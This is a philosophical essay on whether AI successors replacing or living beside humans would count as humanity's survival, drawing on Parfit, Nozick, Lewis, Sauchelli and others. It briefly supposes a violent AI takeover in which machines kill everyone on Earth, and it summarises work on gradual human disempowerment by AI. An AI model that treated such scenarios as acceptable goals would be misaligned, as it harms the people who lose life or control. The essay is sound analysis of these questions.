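The AI line might pass too. Its weakest point in the example is the handover, where it keeps 50%. If the threshold is half, we would be just as continuous with the AI successors as with human descendants, for as long as either line lasted. But if the handover kept 49%, we would not be continuous with the AI successors at all. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on one percentage point, which suggests that continuity is not all that matters. However, premise 1 is not secure either. Parfit thought connectedness was clearly the more important element in the case of his dividing beings, but admitted in 1971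 that he would need more arguments to show the same about us.

Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that remote humans and remote AI successors are equally unconnected to us. Someone who had cared about remote humans because of their links to us might now care just as much about the AI successors, or might stop caring much about either. The second response seems more natural, since the argument removes a reason for concern about humans without adding one for concern about AI systems. Parfit thought it could not be irrational for a person to care less about the parts of his future to which he is less closely connected.

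Most people who hope that there will be humans in a million years are probably not thinking about psychological links to us, but may hope that those humans will have good lives. This hope might extend to AI successors if they could also have good lives, however few of our beliefs they had kept. Similarly, hardly any of our projects or particular beliefs come from the people of 100,000 years ago, yet it would have been a disaster if those people had all died, and not because the few links between them and us would have been lost.

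The argument also doesn't support replacing humans soon. In the example, the human line is ahead in connectedness for the first seven steps, and its lead is largest at the beginning. If AI successors replaced humans this century, the replacement would happen when human descendants had their greatest advantage.

Replacing humans with AI successors could still be harmful even if it happened much later. Humans a million years from now might share no beliefs or plans with us, but they would remember their own childhoods and want to finish what they had started. Their deaths would end these connections of memory and intention.

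## Whether "Would humanity survive?" is an empty question

If the links between us and our successors can fade to any degree, we might ask how many must remain for humanity to have survived. Parfit would probably have called this question empty in some cases, since the different answers would only describe the same outcome in different words. His clearest examples of empty questions are about groups.

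### A club, a conquest and a party

In *What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a club that meets for several years and then stops. Later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or founded a new one exactly like it? A rule about how to restart the club could settle this, but suppose there was no such rule and the members themselves would not know what to say. Parfit thinks the claim that it is the same club would then be neither true nor false. We would not be missing any fact, because the club's existence just involves people meeting under its rules, and we know all about the meetings and the rules.

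Parfit asks a similar question about whether England was the same nation after 1066. William of Normandy and his followers took nearly all the land that English nobles had owned, and French became the language of the court. But most people went on farming the same fields and speaking English, and William kept the shires and many of their courts. Of the four continuities that Parfit lists for nations, the territorial and demographic ones held almost completely, while the political and cultural ones were weaker. Parfit says that once we know how far each weakened, we have nothing left to learn about whether a nation ceased to exist.

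The French Socialist Party, which Parfit says split in 1881, is closer to his case of the divided patient. Even if we can't say whether the party ended or continued as one of the two new parties, we can know exactly what happened.

Some empty questions have no answer. We could decide on one, but the choice would be arbitrary and might be mistaken for a discovery. Others have a best description, as when Parfit says that the divided patient is neither of the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty. But even the best description does not settle whether the patient should dread the operation.

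"Humanity has died out" may be the best description of a world where AI successors continue and no humans exist, since most people use "humanity" to mean human beings. But we could accept this description without knowing how bad such a world would be.

### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit argues that questions about our own survival can be empty too, building on a case from Bernard Williams. A surgeon flips a series of switches, each of which removes a few of a man's memories, gives him a few that fit the life of Napoleon, or slightly changes his character. No single switch seems enough to end the man's existence, so he apparently survives them all, though he wakes up with a mind exactly like Napoleon's. In another series of cases, surgeons replace 1%, 50% or 99% of a man's cells with exact duplicates, and again no small step seems fatal. Someone could hold that the man survives in all these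 cases, because either his body or his mind continues.

The Combined Spectrum rules out this answer by changing both the man's body and his psychology. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories from the life of the film star Greta Garbo and a new taste for acting. Further along, the person who wakes up is more and more like Garbo at thirty. At the far end, scientists destroy the man and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter, and the replica is clearly not him. Either there is a sharp line between the two ends, or in some middle cases the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer.

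Parfit finds the sharp line very hard to believe in. Two neighbouring cases would differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change, yet one would be survival and the other death. Carrying out the operations would not reveal the line. At some point a patient would wake up and deny being the original man, but her belief would not show whether she was him. The line would make more sense if each person had a soul that carried his mind and could not divide or fade. But then the man's psychology should vanish all at once when the surgeons passed some critical point, and what we know about brains suggests that it would fade gradually.

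We could also draw a line and agree to call everyone on the near side of it the same man. Parfit regards this as a tidier version of his own view. But an arbitrary line can't justify treating the last case before it as ordinary survival and the next as ordinary death.

Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, suggest that the self might be a biological reality that persists through everything that happens to actual organisms, and that a theory that works in real life may be good enough even if it doesn't settle science-fiction cases. This is reasonable for persons, who are unlikely to change gradually into someone else. It is less helpful for humanity, because AI successors might really exist one day, and we have no earlier case of replacement to guide our use of the word "humanity".

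### The same kind of range for humanity

Parfit did not construct a spectrum for humanity, but we can by imagining a thousand alternative ways the world might be in 2500. In each, Earth has ten billion inhabitants. In the first, they are humans whose civilization grew out of ours. In the last, humans have died out, and the inhabitants are machines built by aliens who never knew we existed. With each step along the spectrum, a slightly larger part of every inhabitant's brain and body is electronic, and slightly fewer of their words, laws, beliefs and projects come from us.

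Both the bodies and the culture have to vary across the outcomes, so that the last one can't be described as the survival of either a civilization or a species. If only the bodies varied, someone could say that humanity survived in every outcome as a civilization whose members had different bodies. If only the culture varied, someone could say that humanity survived as a species, even if its members had learned everything from aliens.

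If there were a sharp line, humanity might survive in outcome 500 and be extinct in outcome 501, where the inhabitants have 0.1% less living tissue and know one fewer human nursery rhyme. Only some further fact about humanity seems able to explain this difference, and hardly anyone believes in one. This supports the first premise of the extended argument. Someone who believes in souls might reply that humanity lasts exactly as long as somebody has a human soul. But on that view the further facts are about individual persons, and humanity's survival still just consists in the survival of those persons.

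Outcome 500 might look like this:

| Kind of fact | What is true in outcome 500 |
|---|---|
| Bodies | Half of each inhabitant's brain grows from human cells. The other half, and much of the body, is electronic. |
| Descent | The cells descend from those of people alive today, but laboratories grow them and nobody gives birth. |
| Territory | Everyone lives on Earth, about half of them in cities that exist now. |
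| Language | About half of their words come from human languages. |
| Politics | Some courts apply laws that developed from ours, and others apply alien laws. |
| Psychological links | About half of their beliefs, skills and projects come from us. Nobody quasi-remembers our experiences. |
| History | People freely adopted ideas and designs from an alien broadcast over several centuries. Nobody killed anyone. |
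| Self-description | Half of the inhabitants call themselves human. |

Suppose two historians know all of this in complete detail. One says that humanity has survived, and the other says that something else has taken its place. They expect to find the same things in the archives and in the inhabitants' brains, so they seem to disagree only about how to use a word.

The historians may not know everything. The table does not include whether the inhabitants are conscious, and complete knowledge of their tissue and circuits might not settle this. A historian who used "humanity" to mean conscious beings who descend from us could reasonably say he did not know whether humanity had survived. But he would only be uncertain about whether the inhabitants were conscious, and once he learned that, he would have nothing more to learn about humanity's survival. Parfit's view therefore seems right if it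 means that humanity's survival consists entirely in facts of other kinds, but a list of continuities does not contain all of those facts.

Borderline cases of survival don't make the clear cases unclear, just as borderline heaps don't make it unclear whether an empty floor has a heap on it. If an asteroid killed everyone next year and nothing intelligent ever lived on Earth again, humanity would not have survived. "Would humanity survive the asteroid?" is about two different outcomes, not just two descriptions of the same one, and people have good reason to care which happens.

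If AI systems trained on human writing replaced us, they would have no clear place in this range, since they would have much of our knowledge but no living tissue. People might disagree about whether humanity would have survived, partly because the word "humanity" is vague and partly because it has several meanings. On some of those meanings, the answer is clear. If "humanity" means our species, for example, humanity would be extinct.

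### Sauchelli on what we are

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli points out that philosophers who warn that AI might destroy "us" rarely say in detail who we are. He argues that which AI outcomes count as our extinction depends on one's theory of what we are.

Animalists think that each of us is a biological organism. On this theory, no machine without living parts could be one of us, however much it had inherited from human minds, so we would be extinct if such machines replaced humans. The main alternative Sauchelli considers is the psychological approach, which holds that we are minds or selves. An organism can outlive its mind, for instance when life support keeps a body alive after all thought and memory have gone, so the two can't be the same thing.

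Sauchelli thinks that both theories need further detail. If environmental damage led a new species to evolve from ours, and its members still spoke some of our languages and appreciated our culture, many people who worry about extinction would not count this as our extinction. An animalist can agree by saying that we are organisms of *Homo sapiens* or of any suitably related species, but Sauchelli doubts that such an open-ended property could define what we fundamentally are. He also imagines people who can keep their brains working only by replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. Even the amended animalism implies that we go extinct if they succeed, because so little of the organism's internal organization continues. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to prefer the psychological approach, though its proponents disagree about whether minds like ours require living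 tissue.

His verdicts on whether we would be extinct can be set side by side:

| What we are | A new species descends from us | People keep only their nervous systems | AI systems with no living tissue replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisms of *Homo sapiens* or a suitably related species | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minds that require living tissue | No | No | Yes |
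| Minds that could run on any suitable material | No | No | Perhaps not, if they have the right mental life |

If continuity of memory is essential to our survival, an event that erased everyone's memories could end us without killing any organism. And if conscious superintelligent machines had the right kind of living tissue, they might count as some of us. They could then wipe out *Homo sapiens* without making us extinct, though Sauchelli says this might still be a catastrophe.

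Sauchelli is right that nobody can say what our extinction would be without some view about who we are. But a theory of what each person is may not supply that view. A woman who thinks she is an organism has to accept that a dog is one too, so she appeals to its species to leave it out of "us". If she thinks she is a mind, she needs some similar reason to leave out the minds of intelligent aliens. She might say that they neither descend from us nor learned from us, but her theory does not specify how much descent or learning would be enough.

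Animalism also has borderline cases. It gives a clear answer about machines with no living parts, but the inhabitants of outcome 500 are half alive. Sauchelli adopts the view that an organism persists if its internal organization continues to a sufficient degree, and nothing seems to settle what degree is sufficient for these inhabitants. Parfit similarly argues that replacing different proportions of a man's cells creates hard cases for anyone who thinks bodily continuity makes him the same person. Animalists can therefore say that humanity would not survive replacement by machines, but not that the question has an answer in every case.

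### Definitions of humanity

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that people tend to define humanity by what they value about it. Nick Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and he thinks that our species changing into something else need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. However, IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that many writers, including Bostrom in 2002, also speak of existential risks as threats to humankind. If intelligent machines replaced us, that would be extinction in this sense but not on Bostrom's broader definition.

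Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that the definition is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would count any new kinds of moral agents we gave rise to as part of humanity. AI successors that inherited our beliefs could therefore qualify only if they also responded to moral reasons.

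Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two problems with defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Humanity will eventually go extinct because the universe will become uninhabitable, so only premature extinction could be the catastrophe. And if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced us, our extinction need not be catastrophic from an impartial point of view. She therefore considers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The term "Earth-originating" includes successors who live on other planets but excludes unrelated alien civilizations.

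Greaves finds even this definition too narrow, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a war that left a few survivors permanently at subsistence level, might be about as bad as extinction. She then considers definitions in terms of lost value. She also notes that non-sentient AI systems could replace us without catastrophe if they created many other beings with good lives.

None of these definitions requires Relation R. Machines that originated on Earth but had learned nothing from human minds could satisfy Bostrom's or Greaves's. The philosopher Johann Frick comes closer to requiring psychological links in an example that Finneron-Burns discusses. He imagines that humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch, unaware that there was ever an earlier one. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. This is some evidence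 that people value continuity between generations, though the people in his example would also have lost most of their science, art and history, which would be bad for them in any case.

Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She tests definitions on several cases:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely keep themselves alive and cannot rebuild the population.
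- A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.
- Uploaded minds or conscious AI systems replace humans and do everything that we can do.

On her definition, humanity is extinct in all of them. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, and asks how many humans it takes to make up humanity. The question has no clear answer, and she takes this as evidence against defining humanity simply as all the human beings there are. But her definition is also vague, because flourishing and reason come in degrees.

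Her verdict on the wretched world is also hard to accept. It implies that if the world government fell after two hundred years and people began to flourish again, humanity would have come back from extinction, although billions of people had been alive the whole time. It seems better to say that humanity survived in a terrible state. We could still agree with her that what makes humanity worth preserving had been lost.

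The requirement of human bodies matters most for AI successors. Finneron-Burns concedes that from the point of view of the universe it might make no difference whether humans or machines reason and create. But drawing on Williams, she argues that it may matter to us that humans do these things, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects that she needs to explain why this kinship should guide serious choices, such as which policies to adopt. The objection has some force, since people have also appealed to kinship to defend caring only about their own race. But parents may care especially about their own children without an impartial argument for doing so, and Sauchelli does not show that attachment to our species is more like racism than like parental love. Even if the attachment is legitimate, it gives us a reason to want humans to continue, not a reason to define "humanity"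 in a particular way.

Finneron-Burns and Ord could agree on every fact about a future of morally responsive AI systems and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. If a government sided with Ord and declared such systems part of humanity by law, someone who had dreaded replacement the day before would have no reason to feel relieved, for the same reason that drawing an arbitrary line in the Combined Spectrum could not turn a death into survival.

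### Questions that are not empty

Other questions about replacement have answers that don't depend on how we use the word "humanity". Parfit thinks "Am I about to die?" can be an empty question, but only in unusual cases like those in the middle of the Combined Spectrum. It is not empty for the victims of a violent takeover, who would die even if the AI systems called themselves humanity. If people instead stopped having children and lived out their lives, nobody would die early, even if everyone called the result human extinction.

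Whether the successors are conscious is also a substantive question. A world full of suffering is different from a world where nobody feels anything, though there may be borderline cases of consciousness, perhaps among insects. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems can be part of humanity, mainly because he is not yet convinced that digital systems could have our kind of consciousness. He adds that AI systems might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

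Whether humanity survives also doesn't settle how good an outcome is. In the wretched world, humanity still exists on most definitions, but the outcome is dreadful. If a new species evolved from ours and lived well, someone who thinks we are essentially members of *Homo sapiens* would have to say that we had gone extinct, but could still be glad that it happened.

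## When human and AI lineages exist side by side

AI successors might live beside humans for centuries without replacing them, and both groups could then claim to have inherited human civilization. Parfit's divided patient is the obvious model for this case, but civilizations differ from patients in ways that change some of the conclusions.

### A civilization that divides

Suppose a world parliament with human and AI members has governed for a century, long enough to have beliefs and plans of its own. In 2200 it splits. The humans stay on Earth and the AI systems settle the asteroid belt. Each side has complete records, accepts the same past decisions and continues the parliament's five-hundred-year survey of nearby stars.

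Parfit thought the divided patient is best described as neither of the resulting people. This description is less attractive for the civilization, because it would imply that humanity ended on the day the ships left, even though everyone on Earth was still alive and living as before. The two branches also differ in many ways, unlike the two halves of the patient's brain, and most people would say that the humans on Earth are humanity and the settlers are its offshoot.

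It is more plausible to say that both branches are the old civilization than to say that Lefty and Righty are both the original patient. Parfit considers whether the two men might be one person with two bodies, or might together make up a third person, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. He rejects both ideas because they distort the concept of a person too much. If the men fought a duel and one died, we would have to ask whether it was murder, suicide or both. But a country can fight a civil war, and it can be in two separate places, as Pakistan was from 1947 to 1971, with India between its parts. Earth and the belt could be one civilization as long as they shared institutions. If they stopped governing together and lost touch, calling them one civilization would become as strained as calling two strangers one person.

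### Two civilizations all along

David Lewis, who saw a person as a series of brief stages, thought instead that a patient who divides was two people from the start, who shared all their stages until the operation. On this view, there would have been two civilizations before 2200, which overlapped completely until the ships left.

Parfit compares this to saying that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. The patient before the operation is just like any other single person, and Lewis counts him as two only because of what will happen later. On Lewis's view, if the settlers had split into five groups, there would have been six civilizations in 2199, and nobody alive then could have known.

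Lewis wanted to show that Relation R and identity can both be what matters. Parfit objected that Lewis's own account allows Relation R to hold without identity. Suppose one of the two people, C1, dies soon after the division and the other, C2, lives for many years. Before the division, C1 has Relation R to C2's later stages, but those stages belong to somebody else, so C1 has what matters without surviving.

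Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that C1 could not have wanted his own survival in particular. A single shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't have a selfish wish on behalf of only one of them. The closest they can come to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). C1's early death leaves the strong wish unsatisfied for both, yet C2 clearly seems to have got what he wanted, so Lewis concludes that the weak wish is the one that counts.

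He tests this with a kind of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly content with this mainly has the weak wish.

Lewis's reply works less well here, because individual people, rather than whole civilizations, wish for humanity's survival. A mother in 2199 can tell the two branches apart in advance and care more about the one with her daughter in it. If a war killed everyone on Earth in 2210, the settlers in the belt could look like survival insurance for humanity, since at least one of the two civilizations would survive. But if only the branch without her daughter survived, the mother would not get what she wanted.

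### The closest continuer

The philosopher Robert Nozick's theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) supports choosing one branch. According to extracts in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), a later thing is a continuer of an earlier one if its properties grow out of the earlier thing's properties. Resemblance alone is not enough. To be the same thing, it must also be close enough to the earlier thing, and closer than any other continuer.

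Nozick's main example is about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who left Austria as the Nazis rose to power. In his partly invented version, three of the Circle's twenty members reach Istanbul and keep meeting there. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and conclude that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached America and had kept meeting and pursuing the same programme. Nozick thinks the American group is the Vienna Circle in exile and the Istanbul group turns out to be an offshoot. If the nine had died, the three would have been the Circle. So whether the Istanbul group is the Circle depends partly on what happened in America.

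This contradicts Bernard Williams's principle that identity depends only on the two things in question. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Williams said the Vienna Circle was the only case Nozick had intended as a direct counterexample, and asked how it could matter to my fear for some future person whether somebody with a better claim to be me had been killed. The same question arises for civilizations. If the settlers are close enough to humanity and only the humans on Earth are closer, the settlers become humanity on the day the last human dies. A machine civilization could then become humanity by killing everyone on Earth. Nozick could reply that it would gain only a title. This seems right, but it makes it hard to care which civilization has the title.

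Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends the closest continuer theory as a claim about what persons really are, which means that facts outside a person partly determine who that person is. For groups, the theory may only need to describe how we talk about them.

Nozick leaves open what makes one continuer closer than another. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains that for a person this depends on what that person cares about most. The two branches would probably come to care about different things. People on Earth might care most about birth, bodies and the places where their ancestors lived, and the settlers about records and unfinished plans. Each branch would then be the closest continuer by its own standards.

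Even with an agreed measure, the theory can give strange results over time. In the earlier invented example, a human line keeps 90% of its links to us each century, while an AI line loses half at the start and then keeps 99% each century. Nozick considers several ways to trace a thing through time, one of which picks out whatever is closest to the original at each moment. If only these links count, humanity would be the human branch for seven centuries and the AI branch from the eighth, although nothing special happened to either branch then. Another way follows the closest continuer of the stage just before, in which case humanity would remain the human branch throughout. The second result is more sensible, but it means that humanity can be the branch that has kept less of what we were.

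Ties are a further problem. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, workers replace a ship's planks one by one, and somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. The repaired ship has the continuous history, while the second has the original parts. If these count equally, neither ship is the closest continuer, so neither is the original. Likewise, if Earth and the belt were equally close to the old civilization, humanity would no longer exist, although it would have survived if one of the two branches had failed.

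Nozick tries to make ties less alarming by explaining how we care about things. In what Barrette calls the Platonic mode, a person cares about a concept, such as being himself, and therefore cares about whatever relation best realizes it in the circumstances. Someone facing a tie could then care about both successors. But this is close to the view that identity is not what the person cares about, and Williams replied that Nozick's account does not explain our conviction that a closest continuer may not be enough.

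### When nothing distinguishes the branches

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob 2026) studies the ties between earlier and later systems more abstractly. AI developers constantly copy, adjust and merge models, and people may need to decide which later system inherits some status of an earlier one, such as permission to act for a company. Shkrob represents a system's history as a diagram in which points are states and arrows are changes, such as copying or further training. Each change links features of the earlier state to any features of the later state that could count as their descendants. A feature may have no descendants, one or several.

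A rule for choosing heirs is "structural" if it uses only what the diagram contains and ignores arbitrary labels. Suppose that we can exchange two descendants, *a* and *b*, and still have the same diagram. Let *σ* be this exchange, so that *σ*(*a*) = *b*, and let *S*(*a*) be the rule's verdict on *a*. A structural rule gives the same verdict before and after any such exchange, so

*S*(*b*) = *S*(*σ*(*a*)) = *S*(*a*).

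A structural rule can accept both descendants or neither, but not just one, so it can't settle the matter if exactly one must inherit. Shkrob says this follows directly from the definition of a structural rule, and gives a mathematical example. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and nothing in the arithmetic of the real numbers distinguishes them, so mathematicians choose one to call *i*.

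Shkrob describes three ways to break such a tie. We could add detail to the diagram until the descendants differ, although this would not show that the new detail should decide the matter. We could apply an outside rule, such as one that gives the permission to the copy named in the launch record. Or we could change the question, perhaps by making only one copy a candidate.

Human and AI branches are almost certainly never symmetrical when described in detail. Humans reproduce by birth and AI systems by copying, and the two branches inherit different amounts from the people who came before. Even two identical copies of an AI system are no longer exactly symmetrical if they later go through different training and the diagram includes it. A diagram that recorded only archives and laws might make the two branches of our imaginary civilization interchangeable, but only by leaving out everything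 else people care about.

Shkrob's result is therefore more useful for choosing between two copies of one AI system than between humans and machines, where there are too many differences to choose from. Given a detailed enough diagram, "favour the branch made of living cells" and "favour the branch that has kept more of our beliefs" could both be structural rules, and they might select different branches. A tie-breaker would not help, because people disagree about which differences should count.

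### Whether there can be only one successor

Some philosophers agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters in a person's survival, but think that division destroys what does matter. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, calls them Parfitian singularists. They hold that at most one later individual can preserve what matters.

Savage finds support for this in several writers. Raymond Martin thinks it is nearly impossible to imagine one's future as two people at once. Jennifer Whiting thinks regarding oneself as a single being over time is part of what matters. On an argument inspired by Christine Korsgaard, rational planning requires one unified future self. Mark Johnston objects that after division there would be no particular person for us to care about specially. Marya Schechtman describes a life as a story, which seems to require a single protagonist. Susan Wolf gives practical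 reasons, such as the difficulty of dividing one person's property and obligations among several successors.

Savage also argues that what matters depends on how a person's experiences relate to the outside world, as well as on psychological continuity. Someone could spend the rest of his life in a machine that gives him pleasant but illusory experiences, without any break in his psychology. Many people would recoil from this, and Savage thinks the lack of the right relation to the world explains why. Savage's "life trajectory" theory requires that relation, and is meant to exclude division as well.

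Parfit would deny that adding a second successor can take away what matters. He compares someone who thinks otherwise to a patient who regards taking a drug that could double his years of life as death. In division, the only difference is that the extra years run at the same time as the others.

Most of the reasons for the single-successor view are weaker for civilizations. A nation's history can have many protagonists, and governments can plan for a division. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successors divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with their populations. The practical difficulties Wolf raises remain, since Earth and the belt could easily quarrel over old treaties and debts. These are reasons to negotiate, but they do not show that the split destroyed anything of great value.

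The single-successor view also seems to imply that humans could lose everything that matters in humanity's survival merely because a good enough AI lineage came into existence elsewhere. A defender could avoid this by insisting that only the human branch is a real candidate for successor. That might be right, but the defender would then have to appeal to something about humans rather than to the existence of two branches.

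### Watching the successors carry on

In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the original survives for a while alongside his successor. The traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant gives him a card, where he reads that the new scanner copies people without destroying them. A man in a white coat tells him in private that the scanner seems to have damaged his heart, and that he must expect it to fail within days. The traveller later talks by screen to his Replica, who has perhaps forty years to live. The two men are clearly different people, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. The Replica tries to console him with thoughts the traveller had recently offered to a dying friend, but the traveller finds them much less consoling now that he is dying himself.

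Parfit nonetheless thinks that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He compares the traveller's last few days to the half hour of memory that some sleeping pills erase. Losing that half hour is no reason to fear falling asleep as if it were death. The traveller loses only a little more, because the Replica has inherited everything up to the moment he pressed the button.

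Suppose a disease makes all humans infertile, and they grow old while AI successors take over their work. An old woman watches a machine teach chemistry from notes she once wrote. Unlike the traveller, she has no successor with nearly all of her memories and plans. If the machine has a few dozen of her beliefs, her position is closer to that of the friend the traveller tried to console.

The comparison with Parfit's Branch-Line Case is better if everyone also has an upload, a computer copy of their mind. Parfit's claim that dying while one's replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival then applies to each person directly. But in his case the person and the replica overlap for only a few days. A woman who made her upload at thirty and dies at eighty has fifty years of experience that it lacks, and the two may disagree about almost everything. She would have to update the copy often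 to keep Parfit's reason for comfort.

Nozick discusses how long such an overlap can be. In one of his cases, surgeons transplant half of an ill man's brain into a new body, and the old body lingers on with the other half. Nozick thinks the new man can still be the original if the old body lasts only a minute, but if it lasts three years, the original dies with it and the duplicate does not suddenly become him. Nozick admits that it seems unfair for someone to be doomed by "an echo of his former self", and he does not find a satisfactory rule. By the same reasoning, humanity might continue as the settlers in the belt if everyone on Earth died a week after the ships left, but not if they died a thousand years later, even though the settlers would have taken the same things from the old civilization in either case.

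In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the traveller can do nothing about his failing heart. If a surgeon could repair it, having a Replica would be a poor reason to refuse the operation. Parfit could agree, since he allows that two lives may be better than one. Humans living alongside AI successors may also be able to choose whether their own lineage ends. The case may offer some comfort if nobody can prevent that ending, but it gives humans no reason to cause it.

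### Humans who persist without influence

The human branch could also go on indefinitely while the AI branch came to run everything. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how this might happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on AI will outcompete the rest and have less reason to respond to what humans want.

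This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and each step may look sensible to those who take it. The changes can also reinforce one another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually become unable to reverse the process, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

In such a world there may never be a moment when the two lineages divide. A country might have the same constitution, courts and tax office in 2150 as it has now, while AI systems do nearly all the work and its citizens have no real say. On the collective reading, the institutions continue much as before, so the AI branch inherits most of what the country believed and planned. On the person-to-person reading, the human branch continues too, because parents still teach children and friends still influence friends. Continuity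 could be excellent by either standard, yet most people would regard the outcome as a disaster.

Relation R captures part of the loss, because disempowered people couldn't carry out their earlier plans for their country. But they could still learn the piano and bring up their children, so most of the psychological connections within their lives would remain. The rest of the loss is control over their circumstances, which people value for its own sake and as protection. Neither reason has much to do with psychological links to the past.

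The prediction is uncertain. People might keep their votes and shares even when nobody needs their labour, and use them to control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would last once their holders had nothing to bargain with, and some oil-rich governments that depend little on taxes do treat their citizens badly. Norway is also rich in oil but is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions people set up before they lose their bargaining power may make a large difference.

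### Two heirs with one project

Division can create rivals even when the heirs are equally strong. Parfit imagines that he wants above all to write a certain book. After he divides, both resulting people will have this same ambition, but it would be pointless for both to write the book. Both will also love the same woman, who can't give either of them her undivided attention. He thinks such problems make division somewhat worse than ordinary survival, though nowhere near as bad as death.

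In other cases, division helps. If he wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each successor can pursue one career and take pride in the other's success, as parents do in their children's. Earth and the belt could similarly split the survey of nearby stars, each covering half the sky.

Whether sharing works depends on what the heirs want. If they only want the survey finished, it doesn't matter who finishes it. But a human astronomer may want to make the discoveries herself, and she will be disappointed if the AI branch completes the survey in a month. Parfit's two authors write at the same speed, but an AI branch that worked a thousand times faster than the human branch could finish most of the projects both inherited when the humans had barely begun, and leave them to find new ones.

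Shared values also don't prevent conflict over resources. Kant mentions a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France to want whatever his rival, the Emperor Charles V, wanted, and both men wanted Milan. If the old civilization wanted its members to prosper and expand, both branches inherit that aim, and each may apply it to its own members. Their shared aim would then lead them to compete for the same energy and land. Branches with different aims might find it easier to live in peace.

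### When the lineages merge

Separated branches can also reunite. In another of Parfit's examples, a man can disconnect the halves of his brain by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he divides his mind, works on a different calculation in each half, and then reunites it to write up the better result. He remembers doing both calculations, and remembers not knowing, during each, how the other was going. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to say that the man ceased to exist for ten minutes while two short-lived people worked on his exam. If Earth and the belt lost contact for a year and then resumed their common parliament, it would be equally odd to say that a civilization had ended.

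A merger after a long separation is more like Parfit's fusion of two people, in which the resulting person can't keep all of both people's traits. How much each branch keeps depends on how far the two have diverged. In an invented example, each branch has 1,000 beliefs, skills and projects when they merge. The merged civilization keeps the ones they share. Each of the rest conflicts with one from the other branch, and because the AI branch is more powerful, its version is kept in three conflicts out of four.

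| Shared items at the merger | Kept from the human branch | Kept from the AI branch |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 85% | 95% |
| 400 | 55% | 85% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

If continuity required half of the items, the human branch would be continuous with the merged civilization in the first two cases but not in the third. The threshold would be about 333 shared items, and it is hard to believe that one item more or less could decide whether the human lineage survived. Parfit observes that Relation R has degrees, unlike identity, which is all-or-nothing. The merger might therefore preserve a little more than half of what matters in the human lineage, or a third of it, and there would be no further question of whether the lineage had really survived. These proportions are only a rough guide, since losing a hundred recipes would matter less than losing the belief that cruelty is wrong.

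Theories that trace each branch only forward can miss what a merger loses. Shkrob's framework counts a feature as "preserved" if it has exactly one descendant at every stage. Two features that merge into one are therefore both preserved, even though the difference between them is gone. Shkrob leaves the classification of such cases to later work. Nozick requires closeness in both directions. The merged civilization may be the human branch's closest surviving successor, but the human branch must also be its closest predecessor. In all three cases above, the AI branch is closer, so on Nozick's theory the merged civilization would continue the AI branch and the human branch would have ended, even where 85% of it remained.

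These percentages describe what the branches believe, know and plan. People could also merge with AI more literally, for example by gradually replacing parts of their brains with electronic ones. Some would probably refuse, and they and their children would then form a separate human branch, with fewer people and less power than before.

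## Whether continuity would make replacement matter less

Even if AI successors were psychologically continuous with humanity, by whatever standard seems best, that alone would not show that replacement is less bad than any other extinction. Parfit's claim about what matters in survival is about a person's reasons for caring about a particular future, but the extended argument requires a claim about how bad it would be if there were no more humans.

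### From self-concern to concern for humanity

For Parfit, what makes a future matter to a person need not make it good. If a man learns that somebody will torture his Replica on Mars, Relation R gives him a reason to dread this much as he would dread his own torture. The news is worse for him than news of a stranger's torture would be. The same should hold for humanity. If our psychological links to AI successors gave us special concern for them, we would have a special reason to dread a future in which they inherited all our beliefs and plans and were miserable.

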